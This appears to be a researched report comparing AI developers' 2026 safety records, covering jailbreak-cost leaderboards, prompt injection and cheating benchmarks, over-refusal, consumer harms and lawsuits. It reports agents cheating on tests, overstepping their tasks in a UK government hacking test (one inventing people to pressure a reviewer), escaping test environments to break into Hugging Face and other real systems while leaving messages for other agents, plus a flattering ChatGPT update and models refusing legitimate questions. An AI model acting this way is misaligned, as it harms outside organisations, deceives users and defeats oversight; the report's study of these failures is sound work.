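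In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation under SB 53, claiming that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The case remains an allegation, but it shows how vague wording can protect a company even when the law requires it to follow its own rules.

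Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not fine them for breaches until August 2026. The office can request documents that the public never sees, so it may already have questioned a company privately.

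## How do the models perform in outside safety tests?

In 2026 outside testers found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were harder to misuse than Google's and xAI's, and usually less likely to cheat on a task. But Google's newest models did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in content. One of Anthropic's models also took nearly all the unauthorised actions in a British government test. Most testers reported nothing about Meta.

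### The cost of getting past the safeguards

A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to help with something it should refuse. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak. It launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026 with the flagship models of four companies.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,500 attacks built from known techniques, most of them public. Software combined the techniques at random for 1,000 of the attacks, and experts chose the combinations for the other 500. The team tried the attacks on harmful requests in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and hacking. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one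 area.

| | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |

More than three quarters of the expert-guided attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, as were nearly half of those on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Safeguards this weak would barely slow a skilled attacker.

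The $14,000 figure is a lower bound. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it calculated the least that an attacker would probably have to spend to find one this way, if one exists. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls the results "a floor, not a clean bill of health". FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, and these can be more powerful. Many criminal groups could afford $14,000.

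Claude Fable 5's safeguards had failed a month earlier. On 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, the US government barred non-US citizens from using it because of a jailbreak related to hacking. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone, fixed the problem and restored access on 1 July, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. FAR.AI's results came about two weeks after that.

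Still, the strong results probably weren't due to chance, because FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. F5 (2026), which sells security products, also put Claude Fable 5 at the top of its August ranking and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. xAI had made some progress on biological weapons, where experts found ten universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

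FAR.AI thinks any developer could fix these weaknesses, because competitors already use the necessary defences, such as separate filters on requests and answers. Google can afford them, so a lack of money doesn't explain Gemini's result. Both models that failed came from integrated developers, but this is weak evidence about integration, because there would be a one-in-six chance of the same result if two of the four models had failed at random.

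### Cheating on tasks

An agent can sometimes get a good score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it might write code that contains the answers to the automated tests instead of a program that solves the problem. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by a non-profit that studies AI risk, concludes that reward hacking is common in modern agents. This matters for safety because an agent that ignores what its user wanted in a test might also do so when something valuable is at stake.

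Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company in Pittsburgh, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026. In the tracker's 25-scenario cheating test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%. Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, according to iAfrica, which drew on a TechCrunch report. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that three other OpenAI models ranked between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models.

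In its own announcement, Gray Swan gives a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for the best models from the two companies, and lists GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-6.2 Astra. This discrepancy is tiny compared with the gap between the two companies' models and Grok and Gemini. A bigger concern is that the 25 scenarios may happen to suit one company's training better than another's.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, found much more cheating with a different test. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents assignments in ten categories, including mathematics, board games and office work. In most assignments, the researchers planted a clue leading to an answer the agent wasn't supposed to use. They counted an agent as cheating if it deliberately opened the answer, but not if it only found the clue.

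Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall rate, at 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Grok 4.7 had the highest, at 78%. In one run, an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs and then opened them in its next step. Reminding agents to do their own work often helped, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after one such reminder.

### Instructions hidden in content

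Agents read emails, web pages and files that other people wrote. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in that content, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's. A successful attack could make an agent leak private data without the user noticing.

Google's models did best on this part of Gray Swan's tracker. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's models were close behind, iAfrica reported. Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable, with attackers succeeding 94.3% of the time.

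Even the best rates could be a problem for an agent that reads thousands of messages a day. In an earlier contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models, and none resisted every attack (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

### Unsanctioned actions in a British government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well models can hack. On 28 July 2026, it found that agents in one of these tests had gone beyond their task and targeted real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs.

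Anthropic's Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), taking 17 of the actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in one of its 35 runs (about 3%), taking two. Five other models took no such actions in a combined 44 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

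AISI's choices made this behaviour more likely. It gave the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking and had no live monitoring designed for the test. It also set up some runs incorrectly, so the task appeared impossible to solve within the agent's limits. But agents also exceeded their limits in some runs where they had everything they needed.

The 21% figure is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this in ordinary tasks. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left behind messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort.

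A second testing organisation reported similar behaviour by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on the day AISI published its findings, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). These reports don't show that Google's, Meta's or xAI's models are safer. AISI's summary does not name the other five models, so it is unclear whether any came from those companies.

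### The cost of refusing too much

In December, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a jailbreak test but be useless. Refusals get more weight because the harms are severe.

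The index uses four public tests and one that Artificial Analysis developed to check whether refusals hold up against common jailbreaks. It covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It leaves out manipulation and political bias, where people disagree about the right response, and it doesn't measure whether an agent stays within its limits.

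Claude Fable 5 scored 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions when an older Claude model answered the ones it refused. When the testers counted refusals as wrong answers, its score fell to 56% and it dropped from second place to 94th, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. The safeguards that held against FAR.AI's attacks may therefore also block many students and scientists with legitimate questions.

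### Why the rankings differ

| | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost of a universal jailbreak** (higher is better) | $278 | Not tested | $58 | Over $14,000 | Over $14,000 |
| **Cheating, Frontier Hazard Tracker** | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% | No figure reported | Grok 4.7: 50.9% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% | Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5: 4.1% |
| **Cheating, CheatBench** | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 75% | Muse Spark 1.3: 39% | Grok 4.7: 78% | GPT-6 Astra: 47%; GPT-6 Sol: 72% | Opus 5.5: 11%; Fable 5.1: 46% |
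| **Successful prompt injections** | Gemini 4 Argon: 2.3% | No figure reported | No figure reported | No figure reported | Close behind Google |
| **Runs with unsanctioned actions** | Not named | Not named | Not named | GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 35 | Mythos 5: 9 of 43 |

Some of these tests measure the safeguards around a model, while others measure what the model does without them. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same model, but Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to trusted organisations without the safeguards. Fable 5 resisted all of FAR.AI's attacks, while Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's test. Good filters can stop the public from misusing a model, but they don't make the model less likely to exceed its instructions when a developer or tester runs it without them.

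The results also depend on the choice of tasks. GPT-6 Astra cheated less than 10% of the time in Gray Swan's scenarios and 47% of the time on CheatBench. Model rankings also vary between categories within CheatBench. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated on 5% of the software tasks, compared with 50% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, but in a drawing competition Gemini cheated every time and Muse Spark never did.

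Comparing a small model with a flagship can be especially misleading. Gemini 3.8 Flash is one of Google's faster, cheaper models, while GPT-6.2 Astra is from OpenAI's flagship line. On CheatBench, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol cheated far more than the company's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and nearly as much as Gemini 3.8 Flash. Part of the apparent gap between Google and OpenAI may therefore come from the kind of model the testers chose. The same problem affects any comparison between Flash's high cheating rate and Gemini 4's strong resistance to prompt injection.

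Smaller models don't always do worse. In F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97.4 for security, above the much more capable Claude Opus 5 at 94.7. Weaker models may also look more honest because they miss opportunities to cheat. Phan and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, noticed fewer of the planted clues than newer models did on the same tasks. The older models also used a smaller share of the clues they found, so lack of ability only partly explains why they looked more honest.

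All these results go out of date quickly. By December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI had each released a successor to the model that FAR.AI tested in July. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes how the pace of releases and the rising cost of computing power make it hard for outside testers to keep up.

### What is missing for Meta

CheatBench is the only one of these tests with a published result for a current Meta model, and that result depends heavily on the software that runs the agent. With Meta's own software, Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 41.6% of the time, excluding one category that Phan and colleagues tested through ordinary chat. With a general-purpose program, the rate rose to 96.6%. The rates for the other five models in this comparison changed much less.

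Meta's software may have good protections, or it may just make the clues harder to find or use. Either way, IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* can fairly call Muse Spark the second most honest model only if customers run it the way Meta does.

The more serious gap is in testing for misuse. FAR.AI didn't test a Meta model, so there is no comparable estimate of what it would cost to get help with a weapon from Muse Spark. Even a high cost on Meta's own servers would be little evidence about any open models it releases. Those need testing without filters, as Artificial Analysis does on its own machines.

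### The testers' ties to developers

Zico Kolter, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. He later became chair of its Safety and Security Committee and still led it in late 2025. This is a conflict of interest, because Gray Swan published a test in which OpenAI came first. iAfrica quoted Kolter on the results without mentioning the conflict.

Gray Swan also does private testing for AI developers. It says it pays for its public tests itself, keeps control of the findings and has a published conflict-of-interest policy. There is no evidence that Kolter influenced the ranking, and CheatBench also found that GPT-6 Astra cheated less than Grok or Gemini. But CheatBench put Astra well behind Claude Opus 5.5, so a tester with no ties to OpenAI needs to confirm the company's first place.

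Nvidia helped develop 12 of the tracker's 17 tests. It sells chips to most of the companies whose models Gray Swan tests and makes open models of its own. Nvidia's models did badly in the tracker's cheating and prompt injection tests, so its involvement evidently didn't get them a good result. Nvidia and Microsoft also worked with Artificial Analysis on the list of risks behind its Safety Index. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, which gives it an interest in how the index ranks OpenAI's models.

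FAR.AI has worked with developers too. It tested GPT-5 with OpenAI and helped improve the model's safeguards, and both OpenAI and Google made fixes in response to its research, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. Working with OpenAI could make FAR.AI more sympathetic to the company, or OpenAI's models may have done well partly because the company fixed problems FAR.AI found.

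Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and worked on CheatBench, was advising xAI on safety when it released Grok 4 in July 2025. CheatBench ranked xAI's model last, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. Hendrycks and Kolter also worked together on an earlier contest, which Zou, Lin and colleagues describe in *Security challenges in AI agent deployment*. The field is small enough that two tests from different organisations may share people and ideas.

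The British government funds AISI, but AISI still depends on developers for access. It could test models without their filters only because it was a trusted partner of the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI allowed the test that exposed their models' behaviour, but a developer that refused such access could avoid an embarrassing finding.

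## Which consumer products caused documented harm, and why?

xAI's Grok has the worst documented record of the five companies' consumer products. Over 11 days around New Year 2026, it generated an estimated three million sexualised images, thousands of which appeared to show children. OpenAI appears to face the most lawsuits over users' deaths. Meta wrote rules that allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and Google settled suits over a chatbot start-up whose founders it had rehired. No comparable case against Anthropic appears to be public, but far fewer people use its products.

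The companies still dispute much of this in court. Their own admissions and internal documents are the strongest evidence, because the plaintiffs' claims are still allegations.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. Four days later it apologised and blamed a code change that had been live for 16 hours. The change had given Grok old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post it was answering and another not to fear offending people. When users posted extremist views, Grok echoed them.

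xAI didn't say who had approved the change, but it already knew that its control over Grok's instructions was weak. In February 2025 an employee told Grok to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The employee hadn't asked anyone for confirmation, a co-founder told users after they noticed, as Fortune (2025) reported. In May another unauthorised change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI promised to review such changes in future. The antisemitic posts came less than two months later.

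xAI released Grok 4 the day after Grok's antisemitic posts. A Turkish court also blocked some of Grok's posts that week, but for insulting the country's president.

### Grok's sexualised images

In December 2025 xAI built Grok's image editor into X. Anyone with an account could tag Grok under a photograph and have it publish an altered version, and many users asked it to undress women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok made three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

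AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined more than 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. Just over half of the images of people showed them in underwear, bikinis or similar clothing, and about 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that Google's Gemini estimated the ages, so the 2% figure is uncertain.

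Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* that X's safety teams had repeatedly told management that the AI tools could produce illegal images of children or celebrities. X's filters mostly caught such images by comparing them with a database of known ones, so they could miss newly generated images. Safety staff at X also struggled to find out which xAI team to contact, and xAI's own safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. These accounts come largely from former employees, some anonymous, and neither company answered the reporters' detailed questions.

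Musk himself appears to have pushed for looser limits. A source told CNN's Gold that Musk "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image generator at a meeting a few weeks before the images spread (*Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*). Three staff with safety responsibilities announced they were leaving around the same time. Musk later said that he wasn't aware of any naked images of minors, that Grok refuses illegal requests, and that xAI immediately fixes any bug that lets one through.

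The company's response was slow:

- On 1 January 2026 an xAI employee told a user that the team was looking into tighter safeguards.
- Two days later, Musk threatened consequences for users who made illegal content.
- xAI then limited image generation to paying subscribers, which critics called charging for abuse.
- In mid-January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing.
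- In February Reuters found that Grok would still make sexualised images even when users stated that the subject hadn't consented.
- In June an investigation found explicit deepfakes of famous women still on Grok, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026 under state consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that xAI removed safeguards that its competitors used, and that X misled people about the January changes, since Grok's separate app and website still made the images. Virginia also objects to Grok's published instructions, which told the model to "assume good intent" and stated that the word "girl" doesn't necessarily mean a minor.

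xAI, which SpaceX renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool, as Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*, reports. In a separate case, the British MP Jess Asato is suing over sexualised images of herself. The company denies liability and argues that obviously fictitious images can't breach a person's privacy, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*.

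Regulators have been slow too. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, began investigating X in January and had made no finding by mid-October. A gap in the law prevented it from investigating how people made illegal images in the standalone Grok service, although it persuaded the company to add restrictions there. The European Commission's investigation was also undecided in early December. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

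The EU has fined X €120 million over its advertising records and researchers' access to data, not over this, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*.

### Meta's chatbot rules and the $375 million verdict

In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules for its chatbots allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, although they ruled out describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the examples erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked.

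The Wall Street Journal had already reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to teenagers. Meta called the newspaper's tests contrived but tightened some controls.

Documents that New Mexico later filed in court suggest that Mark Zuckerberg was involved in these decisions. According to Reuters, safety staff had objected to romantic companions for minors, and an employee wrote that managers refused to add parental controls, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively. In January 2026, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready.

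The rules are a documented lapse, but there is no public count of how many children had such conversations. Reuters also reported that a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man died after falling while hurrying to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was real and given him an address.

New Mexico's case was mainly about Meta's social networks. The state sued in December 2023 over the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had misled consumers about safety and taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience, and set penalties of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal.

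The jury's verdict is strong evidence about how Meta treated young users of its older products. It is only indirect evidence about Meta's AI, because the jury didn't decide whether the company's chatbots had harmed anyone.

### OpenAI's flattering update and the Raine lawsuit

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's main model at the time. The update made the model flatter users excessively, praise bad ideas, and encourage users' anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and publicly explained what had gone wrong.

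During training, OpenAI rewards a model for better answers. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like answers that agree with them, so the new reward weakened the effect of the one that had limited flattery.

Some expert testers had said that the updated model seemed slightly off. But OpenAI's automated test results looked good, trial users liked the model, and the company had no test for flattery. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision, but did not say who had made it. The company promised to treat similar problems as a reason to block a launch.

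Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, had died by suicide two weeks before that update, so the update can't have contributed to his death. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI designed an earlier version of GPT-4o to encourage emotional dependence and that its systems flagged hundreds of Adam's messages about self-harm without ending the conversations. They also allege that Altman cut short the original model's safety testing to launch it before a Google event.

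OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and blames his "misuse" of the product. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company argues he broke its terms of service, which forbid users to seek advice about self-harm. OpenAI also claims that his suicidal thoughts began years earlier and that he had sought help from people around him. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT as it was built to work. The chat logs are under seal, so outsiders can't check either account.

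When the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It later added parental controls and stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18.

Many other suits have followed. Relatives of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, allege that ChatGPT reinforced his delusion that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge rejected OpenAI's request to dismiss one of the two suits over the deaths. His ruling allowed both to continue, as Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports, but did not decide whether ChatGPT was responsible. The other suit is one of at least 13 that a California state court is handling together.

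In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents people suing AI companies, announced three more lawsuits. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His parents allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that OpenAI alerted neither them nor the authorities, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

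At least one case concerns medication rather than suicide or violence. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT gave her a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports. No verdict in any of the death cases against OpenAI appears to be public.

### Google, Character.AI and Gemini

Google's best-known case involves a product from another company, Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google. The Wall Street Journal reported that they left after Google refused to release a chatbot they had built, partly because of safety concerns. In August 2024 Google rehired them and licensed Character.AI's technology, reportedly for about $2.7 billion.

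Two months later Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to one of the characters. She alleged that Google had helped develop the technology and knew its dangers. Google replied that it had never designed or managed the product and that Character.AI was a separate company. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed, including those against Google.

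In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this suit and others from families in several states, so no court decided how much responsibility Google had. The companies didn't publish the terms, and a settlement isn't an admission of liability. By then, Character.AI had banned under-18s from open-ended conversations.

Google also faces a suit from a father in Florida, who alleged in March 2026 that its chatbot, Gemini, had drawn his adult son into delusions before the son's suicide. The allegations remain unproven, and Google replied that Gemini had told the son it was an AI and had repeatedly referred him to a crisis line.

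### Anthropic

No wrongful-death suit over Anthropic's Claude appears to be public. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, America's consumer protection agency, questioned seven companies about companion chatbots and children. The seven included Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, but not Anthropic.

Claude has still helped people cause serious harm. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money. The targets included healthcare providers and emergency services. Anthropic banned the accounts and built new tools to detect similar attacks. Most of what is publicly known about the case comes from Anthropic's own report.

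Anthropic also agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion because it had downloaded pirated copies of their books. That case concerned how it obtained training data, not Claude's effect on users.

### Machines or audience?

Meta, xAI and Google are all integrated and all have enormous consumer businesses, so their most serious consumer cases can't show whether integration or a mass audience makes products more harmful. OpenAI helps to separate the two explanations because it has a mass audience but rents most of its computing power.

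| | Google | Meta | xAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Owns its data centres** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly rents | Mostly rents |
| **Consumer audience** | Very large | Very large | Smaller, but built into X | Very large | Smaller |
| **Main documented failing** | None found by a court | Chatbot rules on minors | Sexualised images; antisemitic posts | Flattering update | Criminal misuse of Claude Code |
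| **Suits over its AI products** | Character.AI cases settled; Gemini case pending | The $375 million verdict wasn't about AI | Several pending | At least 18 filed | No known death suit |

OpenAI has at least 18 suits against it, counting the 13 in state court, the federal Soelberg case and four from October 2026. Owning data centres is therefore probably not the main cause of harm, because if it were, OpenAI should have a cleaner record than the integrated developers.

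Owning the computers also seems unlikely to have caused any of these harms. As Grok's use surged in January 2026, Musk wrote on X that additional computers were coming online. Having its own capacity may have helped xAI expand quickly, but a company with enough money could have rented it. Putting Grok inside a social network mattered more, because it let strangers alter someone's photograph and publish the result in the same thread.

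A rare problem also affects more people when a product has a larger audience. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. At the same rate, a chatbot with 20 million weekly users would have 30,000. These figures show how many people a weak safeguard could affect, but not whether ChatGPT caused anyone's distress.

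Audience size alone can't explain the harm. Grok produced the worst documented case, although it had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users in late 2025, far fewer than ChatGPT or Gemini.

### Engagement and executives' choices

Some products encouraged people to keep talking. Musk championed a measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent with Grok. xAI told Ani, its animated companion, to be extremely jealous and to expect users' "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", according to instructions that Siddiqui and colleagues obtained. Meta earns its money from advertising, which gives it a reason to hold people's attention. The EU has provisionally found that Instagram and Facebook are too addictive. Meta disputes other EU findings about its protection of children, according to inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht*.

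But the business model alone is a poor predictor of harm. Google has a large advertising business and fewer recorded cases of direct harm than xAI, which also sells subscriptions. OpenAI's update that made ChatGPT flatter users came from rewarding answers that users liked, which could happen at a company with no advertising. What a company rewards in a particular product therefore seems to matter more than how its parent earns money.

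The Grok case provides the best evidence that executives' choices about what to reward matter. Competitors' products could also edit photographs, but with strict limits on images of real people. Those limits were imperfect, and researchers found videos on OpenAI's Sora app that appeared to show minors in sexualised clothing or poses, although OpenAI prohibits such content. But xAI allowed requests that its competitors usually blocked, and kept doing so after its safety staff had objected.

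Better safeguards were available. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that a company could scan images for children and make the model more cautious when it found one. This would slow replies, require more computation and lead the model to refuse some innocent requests. xAI had reasons to avoid these drawbacks while it was trying to catch up with ChatGPT, and daily downloads of Grok rose 72% in the first weeks of January compared with December.

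Meta's rules and OpenAI's update also went through people who could have stopped them. Meta had far more to lose than a start-up, so its failure to stop the rules is evidence against the idea that a large company's reputation makes it careful. Competition and commercial pressure also influenced executives' decisions, so executives aren't the whole explanation.

### How much Anthropic's cleaner record proves

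Anthropic's small consumer audience makes its record hard to interpret. If Claude had a thirtieth of ChatGPT's users and were equally dangerous to each, OpenAI's 18 suits would correspond to 0.6 for Anthropic, so having none would be unsurprising. Lawyers may also prefer to sue the company with the best-known product.

The people using the products differ as well. In 2025 Anthropic found that only 2.9% of conversations with Claude were for emotional support, advice or companionship. It also requires users of its consumer app to be adults, though some teenagers presumably get around this.

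Some of the difference comes from Anthropic's choices. Claude had no photo editor like Grok's when the undressing scandal began, and Anthropic hadn't launched romantic companions. These choices gave Claude fewer ways to harm people, but they were easier for Anthropic than they would have been for Meta or xAI, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses that have little use for either product.

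## How did each company respond when its AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to notice that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. In the largest cases, each company contacted the victims within days of finding out and then halted some of its training. Meta disclosed a similar break-in on 5 August, and Google confirmed one in September after a press report. No such incident has been established at xAI, though one may have gone undetected or unreported.

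These incidents come closest to a matched comparison of the companies, because integrated and independent developers had similar failures within a few months of each other. Several happened in hacking tests, where a developer switches off a model's usual safeguards to find out what it can do.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could hack, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. The agents got out, worked out that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test, and took passwords, some internal data and four private collections of code.

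OpenAI had nearly two months of warning, according to its August technical report. By 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team saw some of this around that time. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that it could continue. A week later, the agents' activity crashed a piece of shared software, and OpenAI discovered that the agents had taken control of it. The company took the software offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

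In June, OpenAI's responders found messages that its agents had been leaving for one another, but the leaders in charge of detecting incidents didn't grasp their significance. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to act sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

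Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its own. It announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and reported it to law enforcement, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alarm went off over different agent activity inside OpenAI's network. By 20 July, OpenAI had connected the two events. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the day after.

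OpenAI's first announcement was incomplete. By the end of July it had also disclosed that the agents got into accounts at four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). In September it disclosed that an agent had broken into an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* reports that OpenAI later apologised. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

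### Anthropic's three break-ins

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) groups the six runs into three incidents, each involving a different model and victim.

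Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In fact, the test machines were online, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional target, and each ended up attacking a real one:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** broke into a real company's systems in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data, meaning data from its live systems. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real and carried on.
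- **Mythos 5** put harmful software online, where 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. It used credentials taken from a security company to get further into that company's systems.
- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic argues that its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' values. It points out that OpenAI's models had to break out of their test environment, while Claude only had to use a connection that someone had left open. The argument is reasonable for the research model, which stopped on its own, but much weaker for Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 is a harder case because it wrote early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that the internet was fake.

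Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions in the British government's test in July. That also makes Anthropic's explanation less convincing, because a wrongly configured environment at Irregular can't explain what happened in another organisation's test.

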